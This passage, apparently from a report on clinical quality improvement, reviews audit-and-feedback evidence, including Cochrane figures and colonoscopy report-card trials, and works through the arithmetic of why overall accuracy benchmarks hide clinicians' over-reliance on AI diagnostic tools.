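Measuring clinicians and reporting the results back, known as audit and feedback, usually improves their practice, but only a little. Baltzer's proposal relies on it as well as on accountability, and researchers have tested it in hundreds of randomised trials. Most of those trials studied prescribing or test ordering, not how doctors use AI, so the evidence is indirect. The closest clinical parallel is colonoscopy, where endoscopists search a screen for polyps and each has a personal detection rate.

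### How audit and feedback works

Ivers and Foy (2025), in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change*, describe clinical audit as a repeating cycle. For an individual doctor, it might go like this:

1. Choose an indicator. A health service picks something it can count, such as the share of children with colds who receive an antibiotic.
2. Measure. An analyst works out each doctor's figure for the past three months from patient records.
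3. Compare. The analyst sets the figure beside a standard or beside other doctors' figures.
4. Report. The doctor receives the comparison by e-mail, on a dashboard or from a colleague.
5. Act. The doctor decides what to change, and the next round of measurement shows whether it worked.

According to Ivers and Foy, measuring clinicians and reporting the results back rests on the assumptions that the relevant part of care can be measured accurately and quickly, and that clinicians who see a gap between their actual and desired performance will try to close it. Doctors who are satisfied with their results, or don't believe them, will probably not change how they practice.

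Feedback is quite different from the prompts in Liu and Wu's experiment, which appeared while a physician was deciding on a case. Feedback describes a pattern across many patients and usually arrives when the clinician isn't seeing any of them. A radiologist who learns in April that they missed several cancers the software hadn't flagged over the winter has to remember this in May, when the software next fails to flag one.

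Audit and feedback also differs from accountability. Ivers and Foy distinguish it from measurement for governance or performance-related pay because it relies on clinicians' own wish to do well. A trial of audit and feedback therefore mainly tests whether clinicians respond to learning their results, and provides less evidence about whether they respond to being held accountable for them.

### How large the improvement is

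The largest summary of the evidence is *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 292 randomised trials. Ivers and colleagues prepared it for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of health research. The current edition, from 2026, has the same figures and analyses trials published up to June 2020.

In 177 of the trials, the investigators compared clinicians who received feedback with others who did not, and recorded how often each group followed the guidelines or standards. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points (interquartile range 0.0 to 8.6). When Ivers and colleagues combined the same trials in a meta-analysis, they found a mean improvement of 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

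The mean improvement is more than twice the median, partly because the size of the largest improvements affects the mean but not the median. If five trials found improvements of 0, 1, 3, 9 and 20 points, the median would be 3 and the mean 6.6. The real results seem to be skewed in the same way, since the upper quartile is much further from the median than the lower quartile is.

The meta-analysis also accounted for trials that reported several outcomes, and gave more weight to trials with larger effective sample sizes. A trial's effective sample size can be smaller than its number of patients, because a thousand patients who share ten doctors provide less information about doctors' behaviour than a thousand patients who each have a different doctor.

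The mean is a reasonable estimate of the average gain across many schemes, while the median shows a typical result. A hospital planning one scheme should probably focus on the median, and should also consider that in a quarter of the results, practice did not improve or got worse.

Ivers and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate and judged 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias. Feedback was also rarely the only intervention. Clinicians received some form of education in 56% of the study groups and reminders in 15%, and schemes with more of these additions tended to have larger effects. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the education or reminders.

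Reviews of narrower subjects have found similar benefits and similar variation. *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, a meta-analysis of 56 trials, reports that feedback reduced unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions by 23% and total antibiotic volume by 11% in relative terms. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* covers attempts to stop doctors from providing low-value care. In six studies, feedback lowered the odds of such care by about 18%. However, the prediction interval, the range where a similar new study's result would probably fall, ran from a 52% reduction in the odds to a 40% increase.

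### What the more successful schemes have in common

Because the results vary so much, Ivers and colleagues looked for features that went with larger effects. They found six:

- The data described the individual clinician and not the whole team.
- The report compared the clinician with top-performing peers or with a benchmark.
- A local champion whom the clinician already knew was involved.
- The feedback was interactive, with some discussion, and not only a lecture or a document.
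- Someone helped clinicians engage with the results. *Exploring the content and delivery of feedback facilitation co-interventions*, a review of this kind of help, includes training in how to use feedback, how to improve quality in a practice, or how to set goals.
- The clinician received an action plan for improving.

Comparing clinicians with the average of all their peers made no significant difference. This is plausible because about half of any group will usually be at or above the average and may see no need to change. The number of indicators in the report and clinicians' involvement in writing the action plan also made no significant difference.

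Trials that randomly assigned clinicians to different kinds of feedback provide stronger evidence about how to design it, but they cover fewer features. In these trials, feedback tended to work better when it compared clinicians with their peers and when it helped them identify the most important problems and act on them.

Ivers and Foy describe a trial involving 144 general practices in West Yorkshire. It tested a package that included quarterly reports, visits from educators and computer searches that found the relevant patients. The reports compared each practice with the best-performing 25% of practices. High-risk prescribing fell from 7.2% to 5.2%, but the package had no effect on targets such as diabetes control, which also depend on what patients do.

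The other trial took place in 25 primary care hospitals in rural China. In hospitals with the programme, doctors reviewed their antibiotic prescribing at monthly meetings, and the 10% who prescribed the most had to give reasons for departing from the guidelines. After six months, antibiotic prescribing for children with respiratory infections had fallen from 82% to 40% in these hospitals, and from 75% to 70% in the others.

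This programme comes closer than most of those studied to Baltzer's combination of benchmarking, feedback and accountability, and its effect was very large. But it also trained the doctors and taught parents when antibiotics are unnecessary, so nobody can tell how much the monthly review contributed.

Clinicians who start from a low level also tend to improve more, probably because they have more room to improve. But *Impact of provider feedback on quality improvement in rehabilitation services*, a study of benchmarked reports to rehabilitation institutions, found no significant improvement on the indicators with the most room for it. Drawing on earlier research, the investigators suggest that staff may have thought their results were good enough, not considered the indicator important, or lacked support from their organisation.

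### Whether continuous feedback works better than occasional feedback

Baltzer proposed continuous feedback, and there are good reasons to expect repeated reports to work better than a single one. Ivers and Foy explain that a busy doctor can easily put one report aside, but repeated reports of the same gap are harder to ignore, especially if colleagues are improving. Regular feedback is also part of the design advice they summarise.

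In the trials, however, Ivers and colleagues found that repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which they had not expected. The earlier 2012 edition of the Cochrane review had suggested the opposite. Catlow, Sharp and colleagues (2024), in *Nationally Automated Colonoscopy Performance Feedback Increases Polyp Detection*, cite that edition as evidence that more frequent feedback may be more effective.

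Both editions relied on meta-regression, which treats each trial as one data point and looks for features that the more successful trials share. Clinicians within a trial are randomly assigned to receive feedback, but the investigators choose whether to provide one report or twelve. They may choose repeated reports because they expect the problem to be hard to fix.

Trials with repeated feedback could also differ from single-report trials in other ways. A single report may come from a colleague who discusses it with the doctor in person, while a monthly report is more likely to be an automated e-mail. Trials with many reports may also last longer, giving an early improvement time to fade before the final measurement. Ivers and colleagues adjusted for how well clinicians performed at the start and for the number of additional measures, but this may not remove these differences.

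Repeated delivery also covers very different interventions, such as two reports six months apart and monthly reports for several years.

Regular feedback is sometimes delayed or left unread. *IMPlementing IMProved Asthma self-management as RouTine (IMP2ART) in UK primary care* describes the pilot of a trial in which general practices were supposed to receive a report every month. New governance rules delayed the reports to all but one practice, and most of the interviewed staff had not studied the reports that arrived. If that is common, trials of monthly feedback may partly measure the effect of sending e-mails that staff do not read.

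Repeated feedback with local support can help improve patients' outcomes. Ivers and Foy describe a French trial in which about 20 of 40 surgical departments received quarterly charts of their patients' outcomes. Local champions led team meetings about the charts, and each department made an improvement plan. The risk of a major adverse event fell by 0.9 percentage points compared with the other departments. However, the trial did not compare repeated feedback with a single report.

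To find out which works better, investigators would have to randomly assign clinicians to monthly or yearly reports with the same content, or stop the reports for half of the clinicians who already receive them. A meta-regression can suggest that such a trial is worth running, but the negative result is not a good reason to reject continuous feedback.

### Report cards for endoscopists

Colonoscopy is a better model for AI-assisted image reading than prescribing, because an endoscopist, like a radiologist, searches images for abnormalities and can miss one without knowing it. In a study of 136 gastroenterologists, each additional percentage point in the adenoma detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of a colorectal cancer appearing after the examination.

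*Endoscopy Unit Level Interventions to Improve Adenoma Detection Rate* (Arora, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) cites that study and combines 15 studies of report cards, covering 1,243 endoscopists and almost 294,000 colonoscopies. A report card typically showed endoscopists their own detection rate and other measures alongside those of their peers. Report cards were associated with higher odds of finding an adenoma (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.45). For an endoscopist who finds adenomas in 30% of colonoscopies, this would mean a rise to about 35%.

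Higher detection rates would be valuable, but the evidence that report cards produce them is weak. Only two of the 15 studies were randomised. The other 13 compared detection rates before and after the report cards began, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have contributed. Arora and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much because the two periods were usually close together, but they still rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

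In a later trial by Catlow and colleagues, endoscopists who received monthly feedback increased the number of polyps they found by about 17% over nine months. The number rose by about 18% in the control group, which received no feedback. Without a control group, the whole improvement would have appeared to come from the feedback. Catlow and colleagues suggest that part of the rise in both groups came from a new stool test, which doctors had begun using to decide which patients needed a colonoscopy.

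It is also uncertain whether report cards help endoscopists find the most dangerous growths. In the seven studies that measured advanced adenomas, the odds ratio was again 1.28, but the confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.77, too wide to show whether there was a benefit. *The Impact of Colonoscopy Quality Control Table on Adenoma Detection Rates* (Deng, Zhi and colleagues, 2016), one of the before-and-after studies, found gains mainly in flat adenomas and those under 5 mm, and none in high-grade ones. Radiology departments should watch for the same pattern, because finding more minor abnormalities can raise a score even if clinicians miss as many serious ones as before.

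The Cochrane evidence is a much better argument for benchmarking than Arora and colleagues' findings, because it comes from trials that directly compared feedback with and without peer comparison. Arora and colleagues concluded that peer comparison was important because every report card included it, but for that same reason their studies cannot show what would have happened without it.

The studies also show why it is hard to judge the best reporting frequency by comparing schemes. According to Arora and colleagues' summary, detection rates barely changed with monthly report cards in a study by Murchie's group (29.2% to 29.6%) but rose sharply with quarterly ones in a study by Uche-Anya's group (15.6% to 26.2%). However, Uche-Anya's endoscopists started from a much lower rate and were followed for 20 months instead of six, so the results don't establish that quarterly reports are better.

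Arora and colleagues also examined the simpler measure of having a nurse or technician watch the screen and point out polyps. This was associated with an odds ratio of 1.25, nearly as large as for report cards, and three of the four studies were randomised. The observer may have spotted polyps that the endoscopist missed, or the endoscopist may have looked more carefully because someone was watching. In Skitka's simulated cockpit, a second person made no detectable difference, but that person was a co-pilot with other work to do.

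### The Ontario trial

The larger of the two randomised studies was *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of an Endoscopist Audit and Feedback Report* (Tinmouth, Sutradhar and colleagues, 2021). In October 2015, the researchers randomly assigned 417 endoscopists in Ontario to receive a report and 416 to receive none. The report was a confidential, double-sided card that compared the endoscopist with the provincial average on nine indicators, including how often they removed a polyp.

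Detection improved in both groups, but not significantly more among those who received the report. The result was better for endoscopists who had removed polyps in fewer than 25% of their colonoscopies. According to Okafor and Ladabaum's commentary on the trial, *The Pursuit of Excellence in Colonoscopy*, the rate among these low performers rose from 17.9% to 23.8% with the report and from 19.4% to 23.3% without it.

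The control group's rise of almost four points is a reason for caution. People with unusually low scores tend to score higher the next time, partly because some were unlucky at first. A hospital that sent reports only to its low performers and then saw them improve could easily give the reports too much credit.

Some benefit remained after this comparison. Okafor and Ladabaum report relative improvements of 1.34 with the report and 1.11 without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.02). Their percentages for the control group imply a ratio nearer 1.20, so the advantage may have been smaller than the published ratios suggest. Adenoma detection among low performers also rose slightly more with the report, but that difference could be due to chance.

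Subgroup findings are often unreliable because investigators can search many groups until one shows an effect. That is less of a concern here because the trial's registry entry, *A trial of an audit and feedback report to improve colonoscopy performance*, lists the analysis of poor performers as planned. The finding also fits the Cochrane result that feedback helps most where performance is low.

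The Ontario report lacked several features associated with success in the Cochrane review. It compared endoscopists with an average rather than the best performers, and it came from a central office rather than a colleague they knew. Okafor and Ladabaum contrast it with a scheme at Stanford University, where endoscopists receive quarterly e-mails and discuss the results at faculty meetings. Okafor's detection rate rose to near the highest in the division. The two acknowledge that this experience is anecdotal, and Stanford had no control group.

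### Monthly reports in England

The NED-APRIQOT trial, by Catlow and colleagues, is a better test of continuous feedback because its reports came every month and included more of the recommended features. It involved 541 endoscopists at 36 National Health Service centres in England. The investigators randomly assigned 19 centres to receive the reports and 17 to a control group. Both groups kept any feedback they already had, so the trial tested the monthly reports as an addition to ordinary practice.

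For nine months from November 2020, endoscopists at the 19 centres received automated e-mailed reports of their average number of polyps per 100 colonoscopies. The figure was adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination, and included no more than five polyps per patient. Colour coding showed how it compared with a minimum standard and a higher one, set at the level reached by the best quarter of endoscopists. Each report included a personal action plan, contact details for a local lead and a link to a website with teaching material.

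On the main outcome, endoscopists with feedback found 7% more polyps than the control group, but the confidence interval ran from a 1% decrease to a 14% increase, so the difference could be due to chance. They did significantly better on two simpler measures, with a 10% higher unadjusted number of polyps and a 10% higher share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one. They were also more likely to reach the minimum standard.

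This looks like a small benefit that the trial was not quite large enough to confirm. The investigators wanted 50 centres but recruited only 36 because of the pandemic. The participants also started out better than average, which left less room for improvement. However, the investigators had chosen the main outcome in advance as the fairest measure, and the simpler measures do not adjust for differences between patients.

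The benefit seemed greater in centres that did few colonoscopies and absent in those that did many. Unlike in Ontario, the benefit did not depend significantly on how well an endoscopist had performed at the start.

Perhaps the most informative result about vigilance is which habits the endoscopists changed. The action plan encouraged them to use hyoscine butylbromide, a drug that relaxes the bowel, and to spend longer examining the bowel as they withdrew the instrument. Those given feedback prescribed the drug in 38.9% of procedures, compared with 27.6% in the control group, but they did not spend longer on the examination. Catlow and colleagues point out that prescribing a drug is simple, while a longer examination is difficult when the schedule is full and depends on other staff. The evidence that the drug improves detection is also weaker than the evidence for a longer examination.

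#### Did the engaged endoscopists benefit more?

Catlow and colleagues conclude that engaged endoscopists benefited most. They could not properly track who read the e-mails, so they based this conclusion on comparing endoscopists who visited the trial's website with those who did not. The 91 visitors found an average of 118 polyps per 100 colonoscopies, and the other 182 found 102. Only 18 endoscopists clicked the link in the report, too few for a useful comparison.

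The website may have helped, but the endoscopists chose whether to visit it, so this comparison has the same problem as the one between pilots who felt accountable and pilots who did not. Endoscopists who care most about quality probably search more carefully anyway, and are also more likely to visit a website about improving their technique.

The trial provides evidence of how strong this self-selection can be. Before any feedback began, endoscopists who had agreed to take part found 103 polyps per 100 colonoscopies, compared with 79.5 among colleagues at the same centres who had not agreed. That gap of more than 23 polyps is larger than the gap of 16 between visitors and non-visitors.

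Comparing the visitors with the whole control group has the same weakness. The control group also included keen endoscopists, but they had no website to visit, so nobody could identify them. The fair comparison, between everyone who was sent the reports and everyone who was not, produced the uncertain 7%.

#### What happened when the reports stopped?

In the three months after the last report, the two groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome or the two simpler measures. Catlow and colleagues concluded that the improvement had not lasted and that feedback should be ongoing.

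The figures leave it unclear whether the endoscopists slipped back after the reports stopped or kept most of what they had gained. The estimated advantage on the main outcome rose slightly, from 7% to 9%, but the confidence interval was much wider, from a 6% decrease to a 23% increase. The estimates for the two simpler measures fell only slightly, from 10% to 8% and 7%. The later period included about 16,000 colonoscopies, compared with almost 55,000 in the earlier one, so a benefit of the same size would have been harder to detect.

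Endoscopists in the feedback group were significantly more likely to reach the ambitious standard in the final three months, after the reports had stopped, though not while they were receiving them. However, more of them had also met the standard before the trial, and the investigators did not adjust the later comparisons for this.

The trial therefore offers little support for the claim that feedback works only while it continues, and it cannot show whether monthly reports would keep working for years. Catlow and colleagues cite a small study in which quarterly feedback over seven years was associated with some lasting improvement in detection, but they leave open whether the effect would last if feedback continued indefinitely.

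### From prescribing to catching a machine's errors

Of the 292 trials in the Cochrane review, 47% targeted prescribing and 35% targeted test-ordering. Doctors make these decisions knowingly, many times a week. A doctor who learns that they prescribe too many antibiotics can prescribe fewer, but a radiologist may not know what to do differently after learning that they missed two cancers the software had not flagged, because there seemed to be nothing to decide at the time.

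*How to Make Feedback More Effective*, a pilot study of the Ontario report, similarly argues that colonoscopy, as a procedural skill, may be harder to change than prescribing or ordering tests. The English trial's results fit this, since the endoscopists prescribed more of a drug but did not spend longer inspecting the bowel.

Colonoscopy avoids some of these difficulties, but polyps are much more common than the cancers that AI misses in screening. Endoscopists in the English trial found at least one polyp in nearly half of their colonoscopies, so they had frequent opportunities to apply what they had learned and see their scores change. A radiologist checking AI might wait months for the next cancer that the software fails to flag.

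The endoscopists also had no software assessment to accept or reject. They could raise their scores by searching every part of the bowel more carefully. Searching more carefully would also help radiologists find cancers that the software had missed, but it would help less when a radiologist has seen the abnormality and accepts the software's assessment that it is harmless.

Even if feedback worked as well against automation bias as it does elsewhere, the average effect would be modest compared with the problem. In the eye-tracking study, readers' sensitivity to unflagged cancers fell by 32 points. The Cochrane mean improvement of 6.2 points would recover about a fifth of that loss. The effect could be larger, because feedback tends to help most where performance is poor, but only if the feedback shows radiologists that they perform poorly on unflagged cancers.

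## Can a benchmark of overall performance reveal over-reliance on AI?

An overall score would usually fail to show radiologists that they perform poorly on cancers the AI did not flag. Most AI systems in clinical use are right far more often than wrong, so their errors make up a small part of any clinician's cases. A clinician can miss most of these errors and still score well, and in some circumstances a clinician who never checks the AI scores highest.

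### What goes into an overall score

The overall accuracy of a clinician who works with AI depends on three quantities:

- *p*, the share of cases in which the AI is right;
- *c*, the clinician's accuracy in the cases where the AI is right;
- *w*, the error-catch rate, which is the clinician's accuracy in the cases where the AI is wrong.

Overall accuracy is the average of *c* and *w*, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs:

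overall accuracy = *p* · *c* + (1 − *p*) · *w*

Suppose an AI system is right in 90% of cases. A clinician who accepts everything it proposes is right in all the cases the AI gets right (*c* is 100%) and none of the cases it gets wrong (*w* is zero), for an overall score of 90%. A colleague checks carefully and catches half of the AI's errors, but also rejects some correct proposals and so is right in only 92% of the cases the AI gets right. The colleague's score is 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.50, or 87.8%, so a benchmark of overall performance would rank the colleague below the clinician who never checks.

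The colleague scores lower because the AI is right nine times as often as it is wrong, so each percentage point of *c* affects the score nine times as much as a percentage point of *w*. Checking the AI's answers scores higher than accepting them all only if the clinician corrects more errors than they introduce. In every 100 cases, the colleague corrects five errors but changes about seven right answers to wrong ones. To match the score from accepting every answer while still introducing about seven errors, the colleague would have to catch 72% of the AI's errors.

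More accurate AI makes over-reliance even harder to detect from overall performance. If a system is right 99% of the time, the overall accuracy of a clinician who catches all its errors is only one percentage point higher than that of a clinician who catches none, provided they do equally well on the cases the system gets right.

The same arithmetic applies to the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which the AI's suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 test mammograms (70%). The table shows what each group would score overall if the AI were right 70% or 95% of the time.

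| Readers | Overall accuracy if the AI is right 70% of the time | Overall accuracy if the AI is right 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 61.7% | 76.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Very experienced | 71.3% | 80.5% |
| Anyone who always accepts the suggestion | 70.0% | 95.0% |

When the AI is right on 70% of mammograms, very experienced readers score about 9.5 points higher overall than inexperienced readers. When it is right on 95%, the gap is only about 3.8 points, and two-thirds of that comes from the mammograms the AI got right, on which the groups differed by less than three points. A head of department could not tell from a 3.8-point gap that the very experienced readers were more than twice as good at catching the AI's errors.

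These figures assume the readers would behave the same way with a more accurate system. Readers who rarely saw errors might well catch a smaller share of them. But if the system were 95% accurate, even a fall of ten percentage points in that share would lower the readers' overall accuracy by only half a percentage point.

The last row of the table complicates the case for having radiologists check more. With a system that was right 95% of the time, a person with no medical training who copied every suggestion would be more accurate than radiologists with a decade of experience. The experiment probably exaggerates this gap, because readers had to match an exact BI-RADS category, which is harder than deciding whether to recall a patient.

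### Better scores with worse checking

This happened in another of the NASA experiments. Skitka gave half of 80 students the automated aid for the simulated flight task, while the other half watched the gauges and the map unaided. Each student faced 100 events over eight sessions of about eight minutes each. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six.

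| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed events, of the six the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |

A benchmark of overall performance would have shown that the aid made students better at the task, but not that aided students missed two or three of the six unannounced events, while students without the aid missed almost none. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

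The aid was right for 88 events, and the students who had it responded correctly to 94% of those. They also caught 47% of its 12 errors. The formula gives 0.88 × 94% + 0.12 × 47%, or just under 89%, which matches their score. The unaided group's total can be reproduced only if Skitka gave those students full credit for the six events with wrong instructions, since they had no aid to mislead them. The aid's real advantage may therefore have been slightly larger than five points.

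The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Evidently, people can doubt a system and still not check it.

An overall score can also make clinicians look worse when they are checking well. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to act as second readers for mammograms from 220 women, who had 95 cancers between them. For each woman, the second reader saw marks made by either an AI system or another radiologist, chosen at random, and could accept, dismiss or add to them. The final decision was right in 80.8% of readings when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did.

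The second readers were less accurate overall with the AI because it made more errors for them to correct, not because they were less careful. It raised more false alarms, correctly clearing 71.5% of healthy breasts on its own compared with 84.5% for the radiologists who read first. When Sossavi and colleagues compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after the AI's reading as after a colleague's. The second readers had corrected more of the AI's errors than of their colleagues'.

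Some of this apparent vigilance may have come from the kind of errors the AI made. The second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses. If the AI's mistakes were more obvious than a radiologist's, correcting them would take less skill. Either way, a hospital that compared radiologists using different software, or the same radiologists before and after an update, would partly be measuring the software.

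### Might deference be the right answer?

Benchmarks exist to improve care, and patients benefit from a correct diagnosis however the clinician reached it. If accepting the AI's answer produces more correct diagnoses than checking it, then a clinician who defers deserves the higher score and is not being complacent. Checking in that case wastes time and leads clinicians to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

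In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without AI, with a four-week break in between. AI raised their accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%. But the AI's prediction was right in 97.7% of the readings, so the pathologists would have done six points better by accepting every prediction. With AI, they were wrong in roughly 340 readings where the AI was right and in 94 where it was also wrong, so they made far more errors by rejecting or disregarding good advice than by following bad advice.

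Economists found a similar problem in a much larger group. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, sometimes with predictions from CheXpert, an AI model that gave a probability for each abnormality. CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average.

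To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to the AI and to their own judgement:

log of final odds = *b* · (evidence from the AI) + *d* · (log of the radiologist's own odds)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds of disease. A radiologist gives full weight to the AI's evidence when *b* is 1, and to their own when *d* is 1. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as *b* being larger than *d*, and automation neglect as *b* being smaller than *d*. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.87, so the radiologists showed automation neglect.

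For example, a radiologist might put the probability of an abnormality at 50% and then see an AI prediction strong enough to multiply the odds by ten. Giving the prediction full weight would raise the probability to 91%, while giving it a weight of 0.26 would raise it to only about 65%.

The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose that 10% of patients have an abnormality, and that a radiologist puts the probability at 60% and the AI at 30%. The AI's figure is low for an image that looks so suspicious, so it should usually bring the radiologist's estimate down. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence moves the estimate up, because 30% is above 10%. In about a fifth of the assessments, treating the prediction as independent would move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction.

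Because of these two mistakes, the predictions helped when they put the chance of an abnormality near zero and did harm when they were uncertain. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so a benchmark of overall performance would have shown no change.

These results suggest that a general campaign for more checking would be unwise. The radiologists needed to rely on CheXpert more when it was confident and less when it was unsure, and an overall score would not have shown them either problem. Trying harder may not have been enough to fix this. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of the radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy and found no significant difference in the results.

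However, the experiment does not justify accepting every AI prediction. The radiologists did better than CheXpert in cases where it was unsure. They also became more accurate when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. An ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists, while the AI alone outperformed 78%. "Accurate" here means close to the average opinion of five chest specialists, because most of these abnormalities have no definitive test.

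Radiologists neglected the AI in this experiment but readily followed it in the one by Dratsch and colleagues. The mammography readers there saw a single category from a system that had just been right ten times in a row, which is probably harder to resist than a percentage. Clinicians can also make both mistakes at once, rejecting too much good advice and accepting too much bad advice.

In simulations of breast screening, automation bias itself was beneficial. Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues, in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, based their simulations on 149,105 screening examinations in Victoria, Australia. Their AI system detected 75.0% of cancers, compared with 66.3% for the average radiologist, and was slightly better at clearing healthy women. They simulated automation bias by making readers switch to the AI's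 decision in up to half of the cases where reader and AI disagreed, whether or not the AI was right.

When only one radiologist read each mammogram, as is usual in the United States, this bias improved the results because the radiologist's decisions became more like those of the AI, which was better than the average radiologist. In this setting, deferring to the AI would raise radiologists' scores on a benchmark of overall performance and would also benefit patients.

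### When deference still costs patients

#### Rare but severe errors

The formula gives every error the same weight. Suppose that in the first example, all the AI's errors are missed cancers and all the errors the careful colleague introduces are unnecessary recalls. In 100 cases, the clinician who defers misses ten cancers, while the colleague misses five and recalls about seven healthy patients. The colleague still has the lower score, but does less harm if a missed cancer is more than about one and a half times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

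Most people would consider a missed abnormality much worse than a false alarm. Even the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made their recommendations as if it were typically about twice as bad. A hospital could count some errors more heavily than others in its benchmark, but it would have to decide how much worse each kind of error is.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each X-ray, depending on the cost of missing an abnormality called airspace opacity. If a miss cost less than $100, the AI should handle almost every case alone. If a miss cost enough, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction.

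#### A system that gets worse

An AI system can become less accurate when a hospital buys new scanners or starts to see different patients. Engineers call this drift. When the AI's accuracy falls, the score of a clinician who always defers to it falls by the same amount. In the first example, if the AI's accuracy dropped from 90% to 80%, the deferring clinician would score 80%, while the colleague who catches half of the AI's errors would score 83.6%. The colleague scores higher once the AI's accuracy falls below about 86%.

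The benchmark would eventually show the decline, but only after the hospital had learned the true diagnoses. The hospital can count disagreements between clinicians and the AI immediately, and a sudden increase could be a sign that something has changed. But the hospital would not see this sign if every clinician deferred to the AI, because there would be no disagreements.

#### Patients for whom the AI works poorly

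A system's average accuracy can hide groups of patients for whom it is usually wrong. Guo and colleagues tested their model on consecutive patients at a Chinese hospital. One task was to predict from the main tumour whether lung cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. They measured the model's performance with the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients. The AUC was 0.849 among these new patients, down from 0.975 in earlier testing at the same hospital.

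The errors were concentrated in certain cancers. Among patients whose cancer had not spread, the model wrongly predicted spread in 4 of 107 with very early adenocarcinomas, but in 18 of 28 with squamous cell carcinoma, another common lung cancer. A clinician who always deferred to the model would have been wrong about most of those 28 patients. They made up only about 7% of the patients tested, so an overall score would barely reflect these errors.

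#### Double reading

In Australia, Britain and Sweden, two people read each screening mammogram, and a third usually decides if they disagree. Double reading works because the readers do not all miss the same cancers. In the Australian data, the average radiologist working alone detected 66.3% of cancers, while the double-reading system detected 79.8%. A reader who copies another adds almost nothing, no matter how accurate the other reader is.

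Frazer and colleagues simulated a version in which the AI replaced one of the first two readers. A third radiologist, who could see the AI's output, settled disagreements between the AI and the remaining reader. This version detected 82.3% of cancers and recalled fewer healthy women than the existing system, while nearly halving the number of human readings.

The benefit depended on how independently that third radiologist decided. Third readers in Victoria detected 97.5% of the cancers in disputed cases, but they also recalled many healthy women. If they switched to the AI's answer in about 30% or more of the cases where they disagreed with it, the whole system would detect fewer cancers than it did before the hospital introduced AI. If they always switched, the system would detect 75.0%, the same as the AI alone, and would miss almost 100 more of the 1,329 cancers in the data than if they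 had decided for themselves.

Benchmarking individual radiologists could encourage them to copy the AI. A radiologist who copied the AI would detect 75% of cancers, well above the average of 66.3%, and would look like one of the best readers in the service. A manager would need to measure the whole system's performance to notice the harm.

Frazer and colleagues also simulated using the AI to decide which mammograms needed one reader and which needed two. In that arrangement, automation bias in the form of a general tendency to agree with the AI made little difference. They assumed that readers switched to the AI's answer at random, whereas real radiologists are probably more likely to switch when they are unsure. The 30% threshold is therefore a rough guide.

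### Measures that separate right and wrong advice

To detect over-reliance, a hospital has to score the cases in which the AI was wrong separately. The error-catch rate does this, but it is not enough alone, because a clinician who rejected everything the AI proposed could have an excellent error-catch rate while also rejecting every correct proposal. The hospital therefore needs both *c* and *w*.

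Even together, these two figures do not show whether the AI changed the clinician's mind. A clinician who misses a cancer that the AI also missed may have relied on the AI, or might have missed it anyway. To tell the difference, the hospital needs to know what the clinician would have decided without AI. It can ask for a provisional decision before showing the AI's answer, or have the clinician read the same cases without AI on another occasion.

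*Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, collects formulas that use this extra information. Two of them together describe appropriate reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often clinicians who start with a wrong answer accept the AI's right one. Relative self-reliance is how often clinicians who start with a right answer keep it when the AI proposes a wrong one.

Suppose a clinician records provisional diagnoses for 1,000 patients and gets 800 right, then sees answers from an AI system that gets 900 right. Both are right in 720 cases and both are wrong in 20. For simplicity, assume the AI changes nothing in those 740 cases.

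| Measure | Cases it covers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy | All 1,000 | Right in 887 (88.7%) |
| Error-catch rate | The 100 in which the AI is wrong | Right in 32 (32%) |
| Relative AI reliance | The 180 in which the clinician starts wrong and the AI is right | Accepts the right answer in 135 (75%) |
| Relative self-reliance | The 80 in which the clinician starts right and the AI is wrong | Keeps the right answer in 32 (40%) |
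| Correct-to-incorrect switches | The same 80 | Gives up the right answer in 48 (60%) |

This clinician's score on a benchmark of overall performance rises from 80% to 88.7% with AI, but the clinician also abandons a right answer in 60% of the cases where the AI could mislead them. Feedback that included the last two rows would give them something specific to work on.

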